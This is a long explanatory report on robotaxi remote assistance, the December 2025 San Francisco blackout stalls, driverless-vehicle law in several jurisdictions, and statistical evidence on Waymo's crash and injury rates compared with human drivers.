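*Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It also criticises Waymo for using agents overseas, partly because of the longer delay. The delay is a weak objection to remote assistance, since the extra distance adds only a tenth of a second each way. Occasional long delays and lost connections matter more. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, reported a worst-case delay of 500 milliseconds. Several companies said their vehicles would pull over if the connection became too poor.

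The report's stronger evidence against the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice comes from an NTSB investigation. It found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from an agent. Software can check whether a suggested path is free of people and vehicles, but it is less able to check an answer about what a scene means, since it may have asked because it was unsure of that.

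### Seventy agents for three thousand cars

Waymo first disclosed its staffing on 17 February 2026, reporting about 70 agents on duty for 3,000 cars. The fleet was then driving more than four million miles a week. Keeping 70 people on duty around the clock takes about 300 employees working 40 hours a week.

About half of Waymo's agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that no other company in the inquiry uses staff abroad. Waymo supervises the Philippine agents through contractors, and these agents need a driving licence that the Philippines recognises, not an American one. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places they serve. A separate Event Response Team, entirely in the United States, handles crashes, speaks to the police and passengers,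 and arranges towing.

These figures date from when Waymo carried passengers in six cities. By August, it was deploying cars to 15 cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), so the ratio of agents to cars may have changed.

In February there was one agent for every 43 cars. Seventy agents can give each car an average of 84 seconds of attention an hour, so they can't be secretly driving the fleet. But this sets only a loose limit on how often the cars ask for help. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without pause could answer one for every 2.8 miles the fleet drove. The cars probably ask much less often than that, because any sensible operator keeps some staff free.

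Cruise disclosed more in November 2023, after the New York Times reported that its workers stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, then its chief executive, replied that people were assisting the cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time. Cruise said it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo's 84 seconds is 2.3 per cent of an hour, so even if its agents were always busy and all its cars were on the road, they would be helping about as much as Cruise's did at its lower figure of 2 per cent.

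China has used far more people per car. Regulators there long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles, according to Human Progress, which would mean 1,000 people on duty for a fleet the size of Waymo's. The rule, which they have since relaxed, was partly meant to ease worries about taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio isn't a good measure of how often the cars got into difficulty. Staff at Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, can also drive its cars remotely, according to the newsletter Changing Lanes, whereas Waymo's agents only advise.

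Motional, a robotaxi developer in Las Vegas, gave the senator a rare figure on why its vehicles need remote help. In 2022, about 90 per cent of its remote sessions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. The share fell to about 6 per cent after the software became better at changing lanes and going round obstacles. This shows that such obstacles have largely stopped being a problem, but without the total number of sessions it doesn't show how much less help the cars need.

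### How many agents does a fleet need?

A simple sum shows why companies guard the rate of requests so closely. If N cars each ask r times an hour and an agent spends t seconds on each request, the average number of busy agents is

N × r × t / 3,600.

Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour, and each request takes an agent 30 seconds to handle. Both figures are assumptions, since Waymo publishes neither. On average, 25 agents would be busy. At ten requests per car per hour, that number would rise to 250. All 70 of Waymo's agents would be busy at 2.8 requests per car per hour.

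The service needs more than 25 agents, even though an average of 25 are busy, because requests arrive irregularly and the queue would keep growing with only 25. By the standard formula for call centres, which assumes that callers act independently, about a quarter of requests would have to wait if there were 30 agents, for six seconds on average. Five agents above the average are therefore nearly enough for 3,000 cars. So few can be shared among so many cars because, when one car meets a confusing layout of traffic cones in Phoenix, most of the others are driving without trouble.

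The calculation fails when many cars meet the same problem at once. Suppose a power cut puts out the traffic lights across part of a city, and 800 cars each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving. If they ask for help at each one, answering them without delay would take 200 agents.

With only 70 agents, the queue eventually stops growing, but only because waiting cars can't reach the next signal. Each car gets an answer once every 343 seconds (800 × 30 / 70). It drives for 120 of those seconds and stands still for the other 223, nearly four minutes. If confusion on the streets means each answer takes a minute, the car stands still for more than nine minutes. The waiting cars may also block the traffic behind them, including other robotaxis, which can lead to more requests.

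### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns to cross, but they also sometimes sent requests for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had adopted this precaution when its fleet was small. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published within days, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog and added to congestion.

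At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo's lawyer declined to say how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets (Axios, *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline*, 2026). Three weeks later, the company gave California's utilities regulator a fuller account (Waymo, 2026).

Some signals were out by noon, and the cars handled the outages for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began returning some cars to the depot because its own sites had lost power. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to agents rose well above their usual level, agents took longer to reply, and some cars stood at junctions waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. and stepped up its efforts to park cars or call them back to the depot. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

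Waymo reported that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and that people retrieved the rest. Some of the cars that drove on needed help first, and moved only after an agent had answered. Waymo says the 1,593 stops include some caused by ordinary traffic jams and other drivers' erratic behaviour, so not all of them were the cars' fault.

The city's account focuses on delays to other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Others blocked buses and trams, one of them for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The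 hotline therefore had the same weakness as the pool of agents. Most of the reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service, so stopping new rides did little at first about the cars already stuck in the road.

San Francisco acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. It also thinks its records understate the problem, because staff have more urgent work than writing reports during an emergency.

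Waymo has since begun alerting staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark an area as blacked out, and cars there use this information to interpret dark signals and send fewer requests. This lowers r when it would otherwise jump, which is much cheaper than keeping 130 extra agents idle for most of the year. According to Blasting News, Waymo also said it had strengthened its arrangements for calling in more staff, but gave no numbers.

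These changes should help in the next power cut. An earthquake or a large fire would prompt different requests from the cars, and could disrupt the phone network that carries them. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University agreed that the main problem lay outside the driving software. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes him as calling it an "operational management failure" in handling many cars that needed help at once.

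### Tesla's remote drivers

When advice can't free a Waymo car, the company sends someone to fetch it. Tesla can first have an operator drive the car remotely from an office in Austin or Palo Alto. In its letter to Markey, Tesla says operators do this only after trying everything else, such as a new route or a short nudge forwards. An operator may take control only when the car is moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and can then drive it at up to 10. Tesla argues that remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for the police or a field worker.

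Waymo has a more limited tool for a car that has stopped beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move off the carriageway at 2 miles an hour, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training.

Tesla's remote drivers have had several crashes. Electrek (2026) describes one in July 2025, when an operator took over a car that wouldn't move forward, drove it up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another operator drove into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour, and a third crash followed in Houston. According to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), by late November federal reports described five crashes with a remote operator driving, and in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the operator took over. Motorhead,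 a persistent critic of Tesla, found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate their crash rate. The speed limit kept the first two crashes slow but didn't prevent them. Tesla gave the senator no figures for network delay, so it's unclear whether the operators saw the obstacles late or misjudged them. The operators were driving where the software had already failed, and they had a poorer view than someone in the car.

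Tesla has moved its other supervisors out of the cars. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front of each car as a safety monitor. In January 2026 it began running some cars without a monitor, but *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’* (Hurd, 2026) reported that staff were following in chase cars. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported that the Austin fleet appeared to be operating fully autonomously.

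By 17 November, Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless use in Texas and Waymo 1,321, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). A registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers, and Tesla hasn't said how many operators support its fleet, so its staffing can't be compared with Waymo's.

About half of those vehicles are Cybercabs, two-seaters that entered service in Austin in September. Asianet Newsable's *Tesla Expands Cybercab To Dallas In First Move Outside Austin* (2026) notes that they have no steering wheel or pedals. Firefighters have moved Waymo's cars by getting into the driver's seat, but they can't do this with a stalled Cybercab. Tesla therefore has more reason than Waymo to keep remote driving available.

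### Hidden labour or occasional advice?

Markey's office argues that if people often help the cars, the companies' claims of autonomy are weaker than they sound. The Autopian considers such reactions to Waymo needlessly alarmist, because nobody outside the car is driving it. The figure of 84 seconds of human attention an hour supports that point, because it is too little to drive a car. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and confirmed that its practices matched the industry's guidelines for remote assistance. Tesla does sometimes drive its cars remotely, though it says this happens rarely and only at low speed.

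Under Antsaklis's definition, whether a car that needs advice counts as autonomous depends on the goal. SAE International's level 4 covers driving and reaching a safe stop, and a car can do both alone even if a person later has to tell it which lane is open. Completing every trip in a city where the traffic lights may fail is a more ambitious goal, which Waymo's fleet couldn't achieve without outside help on the evening of 20 December.

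The power cut also shows that some of what the agents do goes beyond advice. Waymo stresses that its software can reject a suggestion, and in the example of the cones the car can work out the answer itself. But at traffic lights that had lost power, some cars stood still until an agent replied. Those agents were in effect giving permission, even though they never touched the controls.

"Hidden labour" better describes the work at the roadside. The figure of 70 agents doesn't include the specialists who fetch stuck cars, the tow-truck drivers who close doors, or the firefighters and police officers, whom Waymo doesn't pay. According to Blasting News, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's emergency management department, complained in March 2026 that first responders were becoming Waymo's default roadside assistance. Waymo declined to say how often it needs people to move its cars.

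It also counts requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. It told Markey that the number per mile has fallen over time, but treats the figures as trade secrets. It argues that the raw number isn't material to judging the software, because the car often sends a request when it could have carried on safely. That is a fair objection to publishing the total alone. A more useful figure would be the share of requests in which the car would have stayed where it was if nobody had answered.

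## What does the law require in place of a driver?

Traffic law usually requires a driver to hold a licence, stay sober, obey the signs and take responsibility for a crash. A driverless car has nobody in that role. American regulators responded by treating the software as the driver for some purposes, while Germany and Britain assigned many of the driver's duties to named people and companies.

### A driver for every vehicle

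Article 8 of the Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968) states the traditional rule: "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver." The treaty took effect in 1977, and its members must keep their own traffic rules in line with it. It defines a driver as any person who drives a vehicle or guides animals on a road, and it requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle or guide the animals at all times.

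Lawyers disagreed about whether an automated car could meet the requirement to have a driver. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties* (2020), the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith sets out at least three readings of that requirement. Under one, only a human who can steer, brake and accelerate counts as a driver, so at least some automated vehicles have no driver.

The treaty's members changed the text in two steps. The first, an amendment that took effect in 2016, let drivers transfer driving tasks to the vehicle. *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, an article by the European car suppliers' association CLEPA, says the technology had to meet United Nations vehicle regulations or let the driver override it or switch it off. The amendment helped makers of driver assistance systems, but the car still needed a driver.

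The second amendment, Article 34 bis, treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the country's technical regulations and its laws on operation. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office published the wording in *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021). The amendment took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021) in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database.

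Article 34 bis makes an exception to the treaty's requirement for a driver and leaves each country to decide what to require instead. It doesn't make the software a driver, because the amended text published by Overheid.nl (2022) still defines a driver as "any person who drives". The exception applies only in the country whose rules the vehicle meets.

### The American answer

The United States never joined the 1968 treaty, but its federal vehicle standards were also written for cars with a driver. They define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. In November 2015 Google asked NHTSA how a car without a steering wheel or pedals could meet the standards. It suggested that the agency could treat the word "driver" as meaningless for such a car, or read it to mean the software. For some equipment, it proposed treating the front left seat as the driver's position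 whether or not the person there could drive.

NHTSA (2016) treats the software as the driver if no occupant can drive the car, reasoning that the driver is "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

The concession was smaller than it sounds. In the letter, NHTSA interpreted equipment standards for one proposed design, and it warned that naming the driver didn't settle whether the car complied. Three standards show why.

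| Standard | What it requires | What changes if the software is the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | A foot control for the main brakes | Nothing, because the software has no feet and the wording is explicit |
| Controls and displays | Controls the driver can operate and warning lights the driver can see | The software may count, but NHTSA had no test for what is "visible" to it |
| Lighting | A manual way to cancel the turn signal, and a beam switch worked by the driver's hand or foot | The car still fails, even if the software operates the lights correctly |

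The missing test matters because American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA doesn't approve cars before sale but enforces its standards by testing them afterwards, so it can't enforce a requirement it can't check. The agency did agree with Google that no federal standard expressly requires a steering wheel.

Anthony Foxx, then transportation secretary, called the interpretation significant but said manufacturers still had to prove their vehicles met the safety standards, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Rules Key to Driverless Car Future* (2016).

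NHTSA can't change a rule by interpreting it, so it pointed Google towards exemptions. A manufacturer can get one by showing that its design is as safe as the standard requires. In 2020 the delivery company Nuro received the first exemption for a driverless vehicle, a small van with no room for people. The robotaxi company Zoox received one in August 2025, after NHTSA opened a programme for imported vehicles to American manufacturers. NHTSA (2026) reports that the exemption covers all of Zoox's purpose-built vehicles then on public roads.

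Changing the standards themselves has taken much longer. In 2022 the agency revised its crash-protection rules to allow for vehicles without a steering wheel. It has also studied how 81 standards apply to unconventional vehicles, according to its *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025). In March 2026, more than ten years after Google's letter, its report to Congress listed planned proposals on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selection. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) acknowledges that many standards specify hardware suited to the 1970s or 1980s.

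These proposals would remove obstacles for cars without manual controls while keeping the required level of performance. They include no test of how well the software drives. In early 2026, NHTSA was still researching ways to test this with simulation, test tracks and mixtures of real and virtual obstacles. It can investigate a dangerous defect and require a recall, but in the meantime the states decide whether a driverless car may use their roads.

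### California's permits

State laws differed widely at first. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) compares them as of 2018. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed person in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while Florida and Arizona did not require anyone in the vehicle. New Jersey and some other states had no rule on the matter.

California moved from the first position towards the second. Its 2014 regulations required a test driver at the wheel, but from April 2018 the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could permit tests without one. The company had to show that the car could reach a minimal risk condition and had a two-way link to a remote operator. The car also had to meet the federal standards or have an exemption from them, so a state permit couldn't override the rule about the brake pedal. Waymo received the first driverless testing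 permit in October 2018. A company also needs permission from the state's utilities regulator to carry paying passengers.

California's regulation doesn't require a remote operator to be able to drive the car, though it allows this. Waymo can therefore use agents who only give advice. Firlej and Taeihagh describe the state's remote operators as people who monitor several cars and take over their controls if needed, which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

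The DMV can take a company's whole driverless fleet off the road by suspending its permits. On 24 October 2023, three weeks after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect. It said the cars were unsafe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The order removed every driverless Cruise car from the state's roads, whereas taking away a person's licence removes only one driver. Suspending the whole fleet made sense given the risk, because all the cars ran much the same software.

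Smaller offences were harder to deal with because a police officer who saw a driverless car make an illegal turn had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer. It also requires a dedicated telephone line for emergency services and a device in each car that lets them talk to the company. Officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an emergency area. The state can also restrict a service without closing it, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways.

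### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany chose to keep a legal role for a particular person, probably in part because the Vienna Convention still required a driver when Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in July 2021. Article 34 bis took effect a year later.

The law allows a vehicle to drive itself in an approved area if a "technical supervisor" can intervene from outside. The supervisor must be a human who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. Suppose a broken-down lorry blocks the lane and the only way past is across a solid white line. The car stops, because crossing the line would break the traffic rules. It then proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the information needed to judge it. If the supervisor approves, the car carries it out.

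The vehicle also has to check any manoeuvre the supervisor proposes. If the manoeuvre would endanger somebody, the vehicle must reject it and put itself in a minimal risk condition. Waymo's software can similarly reject its agents' suggestions, but German law requires this check. Like those agents, the supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

The vehicle's keeper, usually the company running the service, must maintain the vehicle, insure it and provide the supervision. It must also compensate crash victims even if no one proves fault, up to 10 million euros for deaths and injuries in one crash, twice the ordinary limit. The manufacturer needs federal approval for the vehicle, and a state authority must approve the area where it operates.

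Naming a supervisor gives someone a duty to respond, but it could also create the "moral crumple zone" that Elish described. The supervisor has to judge a scene at short notice, using information the car selects. The power to deactivate the car also doesn't help if the car fails to report a mistake in time, as in the Cruise crash.

### Britain's accountable company

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels "autonomously" only if equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to intervening immediately. A level 2 car can't qualify, however well it steers, because its driver must monitor the road. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance in a way that could mislead people into thinking the car drives itself.

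Some authorised cars will have a "user-in-charge", a person in a position to take the controls. While the car drives itself, this person isn't liable for offences that arise from how it drives, such as speeding or dangerous driving. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and must be fit to drive because the car may ask them to take over. If they don't respond in the time allowed, they become responsible for the driving again. This arrangement fits level 3 and has the same difficulties, because the person may not have understood the traffic by then.

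On a trip with no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must detect problems and respond to them. Passengers have no driving duties. Unlike German law, the Act doesn't require a particular employee to approve each manoeuvre, so the operator has more freedom to organise the work.

On both kinds of trip, the car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer. The entity must have the money and competence for the job, and must ensure that the car keeps driving safely and legally after its sale. The government can fine the entity, order it to put things right, or suspend the authorisation.

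The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers". This is higher than the standard of the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The Act sets out clearly who is responsible for what, but these rules have had little testing in practice, because the government did not plan to have the full scheme working until the second half of 2027.

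### The United Nations regulation

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations voted for the first global rules on fully driverless systems. The version that lets manufacturers sell an approved vehicle across borders was still a draft in early December 2026, because countries have six months to object under the formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) had reported that the rules would take effect in about a month, which was wrong for this version.

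Rejection looks unlikely. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an agency report in the Korea Herald, counts 62 parties to the 1958 agreement behind this version, so 13 would have to object to block it. More than half of the parties voted in June, all in favour. An official told the agency to expect the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

The United States, China and Canada belong to a separate 1998 agreement, and voted for an identical set of rules under it. That agreement doesn't require them to accept each other's approvals. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process for adopting some or all of the text, and can decline if it gives notice of why. The American vote therefore didn't change American law by itself.

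The regulation requires the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists simulation, test tracks and real roads as the sources of this evidence. The system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system and must keep monitoring its vehicles after sale, while the vehicles record safety data. The forum amended about ninety older regulations at the same time, partly to accommodate cars without manual controls.

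The regulation barely covers remote operators. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which indexes the negotiators' documents, includes a May 2026 list of future work that names remote assistance among the subjects the first version doesn't address. GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* summarises a proposal to fix this. The proposers counted 19 references to "remote" functions in the draft, of which only "remote termination" has a definition, and asked the negotiators to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention.

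The negotiators have also been writing guidance, which can explain the rules but can't add obligations. Under one British proposal, a manufacturer could ensure that a driverless car obeys a police officer either through remote intervention or by letting the officer drive. Only remote intervention would work for a car with no steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) shows that the guidance was due for further refinement in September. A manufacturer seeking approval would therefore know much more about the evidence required for the car than about the requirements for staffing, training or workload in the remote operations centre.

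### From the seat to the permit

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct from indirect control, which is useful for comparing these laws. Under direct control, a person operates the system or can override it while it runs. Indirect control, or control by design, means deciding beforehand how the system must behave and what testing it must pass. Their examples include weapons as well as cars. Permits and monitoring after approval extend the idea of indirect control.

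| Law | Direct control | Indirect control |
|---|---|---|
| US federal rules | No general requirement for driverless cars | Equipment standards, exemptions, recalls |
| California | A remote operator linked to the car, who may be able to drive it | Permits that the state can restrict or suspend |
| Germany | A supervisor who approves manoeuvres and can deactivate the vehicle | Approval of the vehicle and its operating area |
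| Britain | A user-in-charge who takes over on request, or an operator who responds to problems | Authorisation of the vehicle, with a company answerable for it |
| United Nations draft | Remote roles largely undefined | Safety case, safety management, monitoring and data |

The requirements in the right-hand column provide most of the control. Even Germany's supervisor acts only occasionally, and within conditions that manufacturers and authorities have already set. Control has moved from the driver to the people who design, approve and monitor the vehicle or can suspend the service.

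Indirect control can also include moral choices. Firlej and Taeihagh thought in 2020 that regulators had hardly developed this part, and American federal guidance at the time left such choices to developers. Germany's law set rules for them a year later. If a crash is unavoidable, the vehicle must put human life before property, and it may not choose between people based on personal characteristics such as age.

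### Is this meaningful human control?

Some scholars would find these arrangements inadequate. The term "meaningful human control" began as a demand about weapons, and *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later based conditions for such control on a theory of moral responsibility. The mechanism that produces an action must respond to reasons for and against the action, and the person held responsible must own the mechanism, meaning that they are answerable for it.

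In practice, Liu and Xu ask for more than this. They want people to understand how a system makes its decisions and to be able to correct it when it threatens serious harm. In high-risk uses, they want a person to make the final decision, with the machine only providing support. No robotaxi could meet that last demand in an emergency, when there is no time to get a remote agent's approval to brake.

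Their demand that people understand how the system makes decisions is harder to dismiss. A company may accept responsibility for an end-to-end network that its engineers can't fully explain. British law would then give a crash victim someone to hold to account, even though nobody may have been able to foresee the decision that caused the crash. A permit is also weak evidence that people can correct a car in time.

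Liu and Xu acknowledge, however, that the concept has no accepted definition. They also describe it as a philosophy under which humans remain clearly responsible even without constant operational control. The British Act might well satisfy that version.

The best reply to the critics is that a driver who has stopped watching has full legal control but very little real control. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged only the safety driver. A law that holds the developer responsible applies to the people who can change the car's design, and a permit requirement lets the state stop the fleet while they do. American diplomats, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, made a related point in talks on autonomous weapons. They said that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve a machine's recommendations exercises little judgement, even with control over every part of the weapon.

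The reply is persuasive about inattentive drivers, but it relies on regulators knowing what the fleet is doing. The Cruise case supports both sides. California's suspension stopped the company's driverless cars there at once, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. But Cruise had sent NHTSA a report that left out the dragging of the pedestrian. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that the report was false, and it paid a $500,000 fine. Britain's Act makes it a crime for a company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Regulators can't suspend a service over a danger they don't know about, so that offence may do as much for human control as any supervisor's power to switch off a car.

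## How safe are driverless cars, and where do they still fail?

Regulators learn about a driverless fleet mainly from the crashes its operator has to report. The largest fleet has now driven far enough for a meaningful comparison with human drivers on injury crashes. Deaths are so rare per mile that the same comparison for deaths remains uncertain even after hundreds of millions of miles.

### How many miles would show it?

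Suppose a fleet drives N miles and nobody dies. If the true death rate is λ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λN), which falls to 5 per cent when λN reaches 3. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate is therefore no higher than

3 / N.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

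A clean record of that length would show only that the cars were probably no worse than people. Stronger claims need many more miles.

| Claim about the death rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| No higher than the human rate, if nobody dies | 275 million |
| 20 per cent below the human rate, with an even chance of detecting it | 5 billion |
| Measured to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion |
| 20 per cent below the human rate, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 11 billion |
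| 5 per cent below the human rate, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it | 215 billion |

The figures run to billions because a precise rate requires a fair number of deaths to count. A count of x varies by chance by roughly √x, so measuring a rate to within 20 per cent takes (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate, 96 deaths take 8.8 billion miles. For the last two claims in the table, the formula is

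miles = λ × (2.49 / (h − λ))²,

where h is the human death rate, λ is the cars' rate, and 2.49 reflects the chosen confidence and chance of detection. The gap between the two rates is squared, so shrinking it from 20 per cent to 5 multiplies the distance by about 19.

A large improvement in safety is much easier to detect. Human drivers would cause about 6.3 deaths over 580 million miles, so a driverless fleet that caused two or fewer would have shown a lower death rate at 95 per cent confidence. A fleet that was truly 80 per cent safer would have two or fewer deaths nearly nine times in ten.

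Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before releasing them. At the time, Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles. The conclusion has held up, since Google's project, now Waymo, collected most of its evidence after it began carrying passengers.

### Waymo's figures

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo publishes their crash rates alongside a benchmark for human drivers in the same places. The comparison excludes freeways (motorways).

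| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The advantage is largest at junctions, where Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles and human drivers would have had about 404. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in 7 crashes against an expected 93, and cyclists in 9 against 65. A careful car can do less to prevent a rear-end crash when the driver behind it isn't looking. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes, only 48 per cent fewer than the expected 169, and these now make up about half of all its injury crashes.

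Waymo builds the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes per mile. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a government estimate, are not reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would drop from 3.77 to about 2.56, and the reduction from 82 per cent to 74. Waymo does not apply the correction to the airbag and serious-injury benchmarks.

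The rates count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, both cars count toward the human rate, but a Waymo usually collides with a car from outside its fleet. Dividing human crashes by human miles would therefore make human drivers look almost twice as safe by comparison.

Waymo uses a Poisson model, the standard one for counts of rare, independent events, to account for chance. The injury rate corresponds to about 182 crashes, compared with 1,023 expected for human drivers, which gives a 95 per cent interval of roughly 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction. The interval for serious injuries is wider, roughly 85 to 99 per cent, because it is based on about 3 crashes against an expected 58. Neither interval accounts for errors in the human benchmark.

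### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested the result with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars between 2021 and 2024. They asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They judged that only 22 per cent of the crashes would have led to a call, even with the doubtful cases included. The method avoids having to estimate how many crashes people fail to report, but it relies on the researchers' judgement.

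Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 per cent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Their rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. They ran into the back of another car 91 per cent less often.

The two studies agree much more closely on their conclusions than on how often human drivers crash. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo's correction for unreported injuries explains part of the gap. Much of the rest is probably because Waymo gives more weight to dense streets, while Teoh and colleagues' figure covers the wider urban area.

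Waymo's own injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is only about half the institute's human benchmark, even though the comparison is unfair to Waymo because its rate includes minor injuries that the police would never hear about. The size of the advantage is therefore uncertain, but it is hard to doubt that Waymo has one.

### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in 50 million miles, but that distance is too short to prove much. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could have been as high as 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. Human drivers on the same kinds of street were involved in fatal crashes about 2.2 times per 100 million miles. That figure counts every vehicle in a crash, so it is higher than a rate of deaths.

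At least two people died in 2025 in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo. In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the back of a Waymo and was then struck by another vehicle.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate rate for fatal crashes, but includes them in its category of serious injury or death. Only about three crashes were in that category by June 2026, so the company's data can't contain many more than the two known deaths, unless police reports are missing. At the institute's rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same 271 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6 per cent of the time, and three or fewer about 15 per cent of the time.

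The record therefore points towards fewer deaths but doesn't meet the usual standard of proof, and Waymo also says it hasn't driven far enough to prove it. As further evidence, its engineers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in a simulation. Their software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This shows that the software would not repeat those drivers' mistakes, but reconstructing human crashes can't reveal mistakes that only software would make.

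### Is the comparison fair?

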